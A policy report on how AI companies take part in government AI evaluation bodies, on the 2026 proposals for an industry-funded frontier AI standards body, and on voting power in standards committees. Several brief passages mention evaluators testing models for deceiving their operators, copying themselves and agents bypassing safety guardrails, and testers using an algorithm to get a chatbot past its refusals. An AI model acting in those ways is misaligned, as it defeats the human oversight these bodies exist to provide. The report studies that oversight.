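# Industry seats in government AI evaluation bodies, and the evidence from standards committees

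## How companies take part in government AI evaluation

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It also tests whether a determined user can get round a model's safeguards against misuse. Britain set up the first such body in November 2023. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore among the countries that followed the British model.

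Government AI evaluation bodies depend on the companies they test. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models, decide who sees a model before its release and employ many of the people who know how to test one. So governments have given companies a range of roles in evaluation. In this report, "industry seat" means any standing role a company has in an evaluation body's decisions or work, with or without a vote. In 2026 leading developers proposed going further, with an industry-funded body that would set and run the tests itself.

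It is unclear whether seats like these make testing better or worse, because government evaluation of frontier models is about three years old and much of it happens in private. Companies have sat and voted on technical standards committees for generations, so those committees have a longer record to study, though only part of it applies to AI.

The testing can be hands-on. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, opens with four experts in a government building on Parliament Square trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot declined, they used a custom algorithm. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists this kind of misuse among the British government's four initial areas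 of focus. The others were harms to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

### Three bodies, one of them a regulator

The British body grew out of a government taskforce that began work in April 2023. Ministers launched it as the AI Safety Institute that November, promising in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that developers would not be "marking their own homework". In February 2025 the technology secretary told the UK Parliament that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), that the new name fit priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on bias or discrimination. The 2023 founding paper had listed both among the things to evaluate, so the remit narrowed along with the name. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the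 institute's parent department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

UK AISI has no regulatory power. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator", and that it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute can tell a company and the government what it found, but the company decides what to do.

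The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This name matches an executive order of 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

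CAISSI isn't a regulator either. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The page also describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government and says it must guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Its mandate therefore ties this small office closely to the companies it tests, and has it argue their case abroad, even before any of them takes a seat.

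The centre also still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, Tom's Hardware noted. A draft bill before the House Science Committee (2026) in June would require the commerce secretary to establish an AI centre within NIST. Without such a law, a secretary can rename or redirect the centre at will, as Lutnick did.

The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. The European Commission created it in 2024 as part of its own staff, and it supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require access to the model for that evaluation. From August 2026 the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

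A government body that can compel a company to hand over a model does not have to work closely with that company. UK AISI and CAISI lack this power, so they need a company's consent to evaluate a model before its release. After release, they can evaluate at least the open-weight models without consent, because anyone can download and run them. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists among the centre's work for April 2026, did not need the Chinese developer's consent. But to evaluate unreleased models from the leading American developers, UK AISI and CAISI need some arrangement with the company, and this often includes a seat on the evaluation body.

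### The forms a seat can take

Seats differ first in formal authority, and a voting seat on a governing board carries the most. The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that makes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokerage firms elect some of FINRA's governors, who vote on its policies and budget alongside governors from outside the industry. The developers' 2026 proposals borrow from this model.

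Companies can also help write the code or test protocol that others will comment on. They had a limited role of this kind in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code and close to a thousand participants could comment, but model providers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the work. NIST gives companies a more direct role through a working group that is writing "zero drafts" on AI testing. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describe these as preliminary drafts of standards, made with stakeholders and as thorough as possible, for NIST to submit to private standards bodies. A company in that group can shape the text before a standards committee sees it.

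That working group belongs to the NIST AI Consortium. Consortium membership is a third form of seat, and this is the largest example. In November 2023 NIST invited members to join what was then called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and work began in January 2024. More than 280 organisations joined. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reported that they included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as nonprofits and state and local governments. On 29 May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the name, announced a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and called for more members. Existing members could stay if they signed an amended contract. The group's purposes now include promoting the use of American AI.

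There are six task groups. Besides the zero drafts, they cover:

- labelling methods for assessing AI risks
- gaps in the science of evaluation
- flaws of language models that matter for intelligence analysis
- standard templates for documenting models and data
- chemical and biological security, a group NIST is restarting from the consortium's earlier period

To join the consortium, an organisation signs a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, and contributes expertise, products, data or models. The agreement must name everyone who helps, even informally. Members may describe their participation in public only in fixed wording, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. They must also get NIST's clearance before publishing any opinion piece.

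A company in the consortium can influence how evaluators measure things and which gaps in the science they treat as urgent, but the group does not issue a verdict on the company's own model. National-security research is even harder for members to reach, since NIST decides at its sole discretion who may join those research groups, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. One member among 280 may also have little influence, unless most of the others leave the work to a few.

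Singapore gives some large companies a more explicit role. Its media and technology regulator set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to develop open-source tools for testing AI systems. Premier members, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, help set the foundation's direction, while general members take part but have no say in it.

A bilateral testing agreement is between one company and one government body. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements provide for sharing information and for voluntary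 product improvements, so a developer can learn about a weakness from the government before its customers or attackers find it. Some of that knowledge is hard to get elsewhere, since national security tests may draw on secret material.

Advisory seats carry no power to make decisions. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, among others, to a board that advised it on AI in critical infrastructure. The following January, the department ended the memberships of this board and its other advisory committees, which shows how little protection such seats have. The UK AI Security Institute also has an advisory board, but describes its members as leaders in national security and machine learning, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and does not present them as company delegates.

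Finally, companies can supply staff, money or computing power, which may involve no formal seat. UK AISI's leaders have included Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leung became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026. People who have left a company don't speak for it, and an evaluation body would struggle to do its work without them, but they may still bring their old employer's view of which risks are serious and which tests are good enough. UK AISI relies on the state for money and computing power. Before it moved to the Cabinet Office, it reported £66 million a year in funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. CAISSI has $10 million a year.

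This ranking is by formal authority, and a ranking by actual influence could easily be different. A developer with a testing agreement has no vote, but it can decline to renew the agreement, and threatening to withhold its next model may give it more influence than a seat on an advisory board would.

No public account of CAISI or UK AISI gives any company a vote over findings. NIST describes voluntary agreements and joint research, and the British founding paper describes an institute that runs its evaluations independently and in partnership with outside organisations. Neither expressly rules out a vote, but both bodies are government offices without members, so it is hard to see where a company vote would fit. Whatever influence developers have there must come from what they agree to show evaluators, the methods they help write, the people who move between companies and the two bodies,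 and their standing with the politicians who control the budget.

### Why standards committees are a useful comparison

A standards body is an organisation whose committees write technical specifications, usually by consensus and ballot, for things like the dimensions of a shipping container or the way two phones exchange data. Typically a member proposes a project, a small working group writes a draft, the wider membership comments, the group revises, and the members vote. Most standards are voluntary in law, but a manufacturer may have little choice in practice because customers or regulators ask for them.

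Companies pay most of the people who write standards. Rival companies sit on the same committees, and each has products and patents that one wording would favour over another. Consumer groups, academics and public officials also take part, but they generally have less money and time. AI evaluation bodies face much the same problem, because the people who know most about the technology have a stake in the result. Many standards bodies keep attendance lists, successive drafts, comments and ballot results, so researchers can check who attended, whose text was kept and who gained. Outsiders can't yet check this for testing agreements between governments and developers.

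Government AI evaluation is also directly linked to standards committees. NIST intends its zero drafts for these committees, and the OECD's entry on UK AISI lists work on international AI standards among the institute's activities. Some of the rules for testing AI will therefore come from the kind of committee that researchers have studied.

The comparison with standards committees has limits. A company that tries to tilt a standard faces competitors on the committee who have good reason to object, but in a bilateral agreement it faces only the government's evaluators. A standard also applies to everyone who adopts it, whereas an evaluation produces a finding about one company's product, often in confidence and shortly before a launch. People notice a bad connector standard when the plugs don't fit, but a weak test for bioweapons capability can appear to work for years. The committee record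 should therefore be a better guide to consortium work and drafting protocols than to discussions between evaluators and a developer about a particular result.

### Capture, and what to judge a seat by

The usual fear about industry seats is capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Later scholars have asked for more evidence before using the word. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), require a repeated shift away from the public interest that the industry intends and brings about. By that test, neither a company's seat on a committee nor a decision that pleases the company proves capture. The test also separates capture from political control. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center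 for AI safety* (2026), carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre could lose its independence through such an arrangement even if no company had sought it.

Capture is hard to observe directly, so it helps to ask what a given seat does to three more concrete things.

Rigour is how likely a test is to find a dangerous capability or weak safeguard that exists, and how well the evidence supports the conclusion. A test can be fair to every company and still lack rigour, for instance if the evaluators give up before finding the prompts that a patient attacker would find.

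Access for evaluators includes the model itself, versions of it without safeguards, the developer's own test results, and enough time before release to use them.

An evaluation body is independent if it can choose what it tests, reach its own conclusions and publish them without approval from the company or anyone acting for it. The British founding paper similarly promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". The definition should also cover political pressure, since a developer that cannot sway the evaluators may be able to sway the minister who oversees them.

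A company's seat can make government evaluation more rigorous but less independent. When a developer gives CAISI a model with its safeguards removed, evaluators gain access to capabilities that the safeguards would block and can measure them more rigorously. But the developer can stop providing such models, so evaluators who want access to the next one have a reason to soften their report on the current one.

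## Proposals for an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI

The British and American evaluation bodies are publicly funded, and there is no sign that companies vote on their findings. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a standards body that would test frontier models before release, with the industry paying most of its costs. The body would therefore test his own company's models.

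### The framework of July 2026

Hassabis models his proposed standards body on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. Like FINRA, it would have federal oversight. He argues that companies should provide most of the money because the body would need to attract world-class technical staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing.

Hassabis wrote little about the board in his 14 July essay. He wants it to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to download. He does not say how many seats companies would get, and he does not promise the independent members a majority. He went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describing a mostly independent board that would include winners of the Turing Award, the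 best-known prize in computing, as well as people from industry, government and open-source development. He did not explain in either place who would choose the independent members. That could matter as much as their number, since experts chosen by the companies may be slower to fail a company's model.

A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, which the body would choose and keep updating. Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab", whether American or foreign and whether its models were open or closed. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Hassabis expects companies to want the label for its prestige, but it would also bring obligations. The board could therefore move a threshold to change which of its members' competitors face a review.

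Frontier labs would share each new model with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure what the model could do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security was at stake. They would also look for signs of deception and for attempts by AI agents to bypass safety guardrails. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first and dropping any that have become too easy.

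The companies would at first help to develop the tests given to their own models. Hassabis writes that the body should later have enough technical skill to create its own "held-out" tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot train their models to pass. He sets no date for this change.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer who handed over a model two days before launch would still be within it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) instead described the period as "at least 30 days", which would guarantee evaluators a month. Evaluators who need weeks to find a way past a model's safeguards would want a minimum.

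Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026, but he gave no timetable for making the tests compulsory and did not say who would judge whether the tests worked.

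Yoshua Bengio, who sits on UK AISI's advisory board, objected to this gap. According to Kahn, Bengio understood the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. His objection is strong because, without a deadline, companies on the board would help decide when their own obligations began, and each could withhold a model it expected to do badly.

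### Why developers want to pay for it

The best argument for industry money is that governments are short of people who can evaluate frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by a former chief AI adviser to NIST, argues that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law similarly argues, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging whether developers' safeguards are adequate. The US evaluation centre has $10 million a year for all its work. A private body could pay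 more than the civil service and buy computing power without waiting for Congress.

An industry-funded standards body might also move faster than a federal agency, which usually has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and defend the final version in court. That is hard to do for tests that change every three months.

Developers were also unhappy with the US government's handling of their latest models. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, Axios reported. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, and released it to the public after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog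 to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story syndicated in Claims Journal, reported that both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety issues officials had identified. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call".

With written test protocols, a company would at least know in advance what its model had to pass. The protocols could also make it harder for officials to favour one developer over another. Gadinis (2026) makes a related case in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator under White House control. Federal supervision would still allow some political influence, since the president appoints the heads of the supervising agencies.

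These are good reasons to want a well-funded body that can hire freely and has clear rules, but they don't show that the companies should help govern it. Congress could charge frontier developers a compulsory fee and give them no seats. The specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations propose a more limited separation, in which industry could pay for shared testing equipment but funding for the standards themselves would come from neutral sources.

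Having companies on the board could improve testing in a way that a fee would not. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them, so each has some reason to want its rivals tested properly, and its engineers may know where to look for flaws. That incentive is weaker when the companies share a weakness that would be expensive to fix.

### What Amodei and Altman wanted instead

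Two other chief executives had already published plans. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies planes as safe to fly. Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside the essay.

Amodei's plan would require testing for models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would test for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or deter a model's deployment if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to these four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

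Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. The main difference from Hassabis's plan is therefore who makes the final decision. Under Amodei's plan the government could stop a release from the first day, whereas under Hassabis's plan nobody could until the voluntary period ended. The plans also differ in whether the entry threshold is based on computing power or benchmarks. A developer knows how much computing power it has used before testing starts, and a committee would find that figure harder to dispute than a choice of benchmarks. But computing power is a crude measure, and a threshold based on it could miss a dangerous model that took little computing power to train.

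In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse AI capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) lists his models for the forum as aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Governments and independent experts would take part. Altman wrote that the forum could guard against commercial pressures that lead to unsafe racing.

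He had already taken the idea to the G7 summit in June. An OpenAI executive told reporters afterwards that support for it was growing among the countries and businesses there, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept the companies' offer only if government and civil society help set the standards and the standards are enforceable.

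Enforcement is the weak point of Altman's plan. Outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre while a company trains a model, which makes training harder to inspect than uranium enrichment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compares the three plans, describes access to frontier models and markets as Altman's leverage for compliance, so the forum's main sanction would be to withhold that access. This might work on a country that wants American AI, but it would do less to restrain the American companies that make it, unless their own government also enforced the rules.

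All three executives want outside testing of frontier models before release and want the United States to lead. Critics quoted by Axios fear that such rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process.

### From a federal plan to a private one

Hassabis's version seemed to be winning at first. He had briefed the Trump administration, other developers and European officials for months before publishing it, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

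According to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and it had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Bloomberg did not specify who would fund the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor because its expertise is in financial markets and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a listed company at the time.

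The administration's plan, unlike the one in Hassabis's essay, would have had Wall Street firms join the AI companies in setting safety standards. The firms were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Banks suffer when a model helps somebody break into their systems, so they have a commercial reason to want strict tests, at least in cybersecurity. They also have the money to send experts.

The plan then stalled. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The fullest account of what followed is 李's Chinese-language article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information. 李 writes that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled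 after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in mid-September that the three companies had been in talks even before Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or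 early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

The proposed body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should meet the voluntary commitments they have made, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the government's centre lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the authority to add to the centre's work, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the testing.

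The companies had also not settled who could join. 李 reports that the authority would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, and that the first round was not expected to include Meta or many open-source developers. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's own evaluation centre. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano's two roles suggest that few people have the right expertise, and that it would be hard to fill such a body with experts who have no ties to a developer.

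Hassabis's voluntary stage was meant to lead to a legal requirement, which only a government can impose, so dropping federal oversight changes the proposal substantially. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. The authority could publish the name of a developer that broke the rules or refuse to certify an auditor. Large customers might also insist on compliance, but a company that disliked a finding could still leave the authority.

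Adding legal force later might not be simple either. Frazier asks whether a FINRA for AI would survive a constitutional challenge. American courts have generally let private bodies help regulate an industry when a public agency supervises them and can overrule their decisions. A body that the companies had designed to work without a supervisor would need to be redesigned before it could rely on this precedent.

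Several critics reject private standards as a substitute for public ones. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, sees a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations under public oversight. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight cannot write them. It says developers have backslid on their own safety commitments over the past year. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a joint organisation for safety standards, the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had been involved in its work doubted that another new body would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an organisation.

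### FINRA's structure and record

Both the federal plan and the private one borrow from FINRA, so its record is the closest thing to a test of the idea. On paper, FINRA has much stronger protections than the Standards Authority would. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, and they fund it through fees. FINRA can fine or suspend a firm, or expel it from the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

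Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. FINRA reserves some industry seats for firms of a particular size, which stops the largest brokerages from taking them all. A Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that a public majority can still weaken through "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities. A count of seats would not reveal this, because those members would still be counted as public.

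FINRA's critics say it goes easy on the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting brokerages ahead of the investors it should protect, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement, has said its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply fully.

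SLCG Economic Consulting makes the most specific charge. FINRA had gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but SLCG found that it labeled no firms in the first year. By SLCG's own analysis, at least 13 firms deserved the label, based on public information about customer complaints, regulatory actions and links to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it has a commercial interest in finding misconduct that regulators have missed.

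That interest matters more for the figure of 13, which depends on how SLCG read the records, than for the zero, since anyone can check whether FINRA labelled a firm. The zero may also reflect changes firms made before FINRA reached a decision, because its rule lets a firm contest the label and gives it one chance to cut staff and so fall below the threshold. A year is also a short trial for a new power. The finding is a reason to suspect leniency, but it doesn't show how much of any leniency came from industry funding.

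The other complaints have the same problem. None of them compares FINRA with a government agency overseeing similar firms, and government agencies can be lenient too. Still, informed critics remain unconvinced that FINRA is tough on large firms, even though it has a public majority on its board, a federal supervisor and the power to expel members. An AI body with fewer of these protections should expect at least as much suspicion.

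An AI standards body would in some ways have a harder task than FINRA. FINRA has thousands of member firms and can operate without any one of them. An AI standards body might get most of its money from three or four companies, and if any of them left, it could lose a large part of its budget and its access to some of the most capable models. FINRA's examiners also work with established rules about how brokers should treat customers, while the science of testing frontier models is still unsettled. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every leading model would hold many such secrets and be a major target for spies.

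### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

The same authors think the credit-rating business is the closest parallel for companies that pay their own evaluators. A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-based investments that later collapsed. The banks selling these investments paid for the ratings, and a bank that expected a poor one could go to another agency. The payments were not the only cause, because the agencies' models also had serious flaws, but the payments gave the agencies little reason to look for those flaws.

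Hassabis's plan avoids part of this problem. With a single standards body, a developer could not choose a more lenient one, and the body would not lose a fee each time it failed a model. Developers could still pressure the body collectively through its budget, or individually by refusing to submit a model during the voluntary stage.

The Standards Authority could allow developers to shop for lenient auditors. It would certify independent auditors, but if each developer chose and paid its own, the auditors would have the same reason to please their clients that the rating agencies had. Amodei's plan carries a similar risk if it relies on several private evaluators, though government inspectors could withdraw an evaluator's authorisation. Under the companies' plan, the only check on a lenient auditor would be a body set up by the auditor's own clients.

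## Voting power in standards committees

The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have not announced who would sit on its board or how many votes a decision would need. Some long-established standards bodies let only countries vote, while others give companies votes weighted by turnover.

### How a draft becomes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the world's formal standards, including some on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution. Both organisations have worked under a single set of procedures since 5 October 2026, the start date ISO gave its committees in May (ISO, 2026).

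Under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), a project begins with a proposal, usually from a national body. P-members, the countries that take an active part in the committee, have 12 weeks to vote on it. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, nominate experts. The experts then write a working draft and revise it until they reach consensus.

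The committee circulates this draft for at least eight weeks of comments and must respond to every comment. The committee's chair then usually judges, without a vote, whether the members have reached consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are important, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. If the chair is in doubt, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough.

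Every national body then has 12 weeks to vote on the full text, whether or not it is a P-member. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, nor do votes against the draft that lack technical comments. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it normally holds a final six-week vote with the same thresholds.

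Nobody can change the technical content during the final vote on a standard, so a country that dislikes one clause has to accept the whole text or vote against it. The experts have settled most of the content by then, and a company can influence their work without a vote. Votes matter most when members disagree about whether a standard should exist or whether a draft is good enough to publish.

### Who gets to vote

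A company cannot vote at ISO or IEC, but it can join the national committee that decides how its country votes. A multinational can do this in many countries at once through its subsidiaries. Each participating country (P-member) has an equal vote, so a company may find it easier to win over several small national committees than one large one.

The European Union recognises three standards organisations: CENELEC for electrical equipment, ETSI for telecommunications and CEN for most other industries. Like ISO, CEN and CENELEC have national members, but they give more weight to populous countries. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), CEN adopts a European standard if at least 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries casting them have at least 65% of the total population of the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of its members voting and 71% of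 their weighted votes. A few large countries can therefore block a text that most members support, but they cannot adopt one alone.

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page for members, says a national body should abstain if it cannot reach consensus on a national position. CEN leaves abstentions out of the count. A company that expects to lose in a country can therefore still remove a vote against its proposal if it can keep the national committee divided.

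ETSI lets companies join and vote directly. Under ETSI's directives (2026), a larger company's voting weight depends on its worldwide turnover from electronic communications. A company with turnover of up to €135 million has 4 votes, and one with more than €8 billion has 29. Small and medium-sized enterprises, universities and non-profit associations of users have 3 votes each. A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass.

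The largest companies therefore have nearly ten times the votes of a consumer group. Votes rise much more slowly than turnover, though. A company just over the €8 billion threshold has about 60 times the turnover of one at €135 million but only about seven times the votes. A corporate group can cast only one weighted vote, so a multinational cannot gain votes by enrolling subsidiaries. Large companies can still block a proposal by voting together. If ETSI's members cast 1,000 votes, eleven companies with 29 votes each could block it.

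ETSI normally votes by secret ballot. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether companies voted as a bloc, though it also makes it harder for a bloc's organiser to check that members voted as they promised.

In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the private organisations that write national standards. Its balance rule limits the share of a voting group that any one interest can hold. Under the traditional criteria in its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025), no interest category, such as producers or users, should make up more than a third of the group for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. Accredited organisations had to confirm in early 2026 that they complied with this edition (ANSI, 2026).

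ANSI offers a two-thirds approval threshold as an example of how to measure consensus. Under that threshold, the one-third limit prevents producers from blocking a safety standard that all the other members support, provided everyone votes. For other standards, producers may hold up to half the seats, with which they could block any standard they disliked but could not adopt one by themselves.

The balance rule is also weaker than it appears. A group that lacks balance must try to recruit members from the missing interests, but it doesn't have to succeed. Nobody has to check whether one company or industry dominates the process unless an affected party complains in writing. Organisations normally classify consultants by the interests of whoever they represent, which works only if consultants disclose who is paying them.

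The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standards include Wi-Fi, runs two kinds of ballot. In an individual ballot, each engineer has one vote and should use their own technical judgement. In an entity ballot, each company or other organisation has one vote, however many engineers it sends. To pass under either method, a standard needs ballots from at least 75% of the voting group, and at least 75% of the votes for or against must be in favour. Individual ballots give independent experts a say, but if a company has twenty employees in the group and they all vote alike, it effectively has twenty votes.

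### How much power a minority bloc has

Suppose an AI standards body has a board of nine, with four members from AI companies and five independents. A proposal needs a simple majority of five votes, so the independents can decide any vote if they all agree. But suppose the industry members always vote together for their proposal, while each independent is equally likely to vote yes or no, whatever the others do.

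The industry bloc now needs only one independent to agree with it. It loses only if all five independents vote no. The chance of that is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, so the bloc wins 31 times in 32.

If the board required six votes, the bloc would need two of the five independents. The five can vote in 32 equally likely ways. In one of these nobody votes yes, and in five exactly one person does. The bloc loses in those six cases and wins in the other 26.

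The drawback of requiring six votes is that it gives the industry bloc a veto. Under a simple majority, the five independents can pass a proposal on their own if they all agree, but under a six-vote rule they also need at least one industry vote. The higher threshold therefore helps protect the public when the board is voting to approve a model for release, but not when it is voting to stop a release or adopt a stricter test, because the four industry members can block either one.

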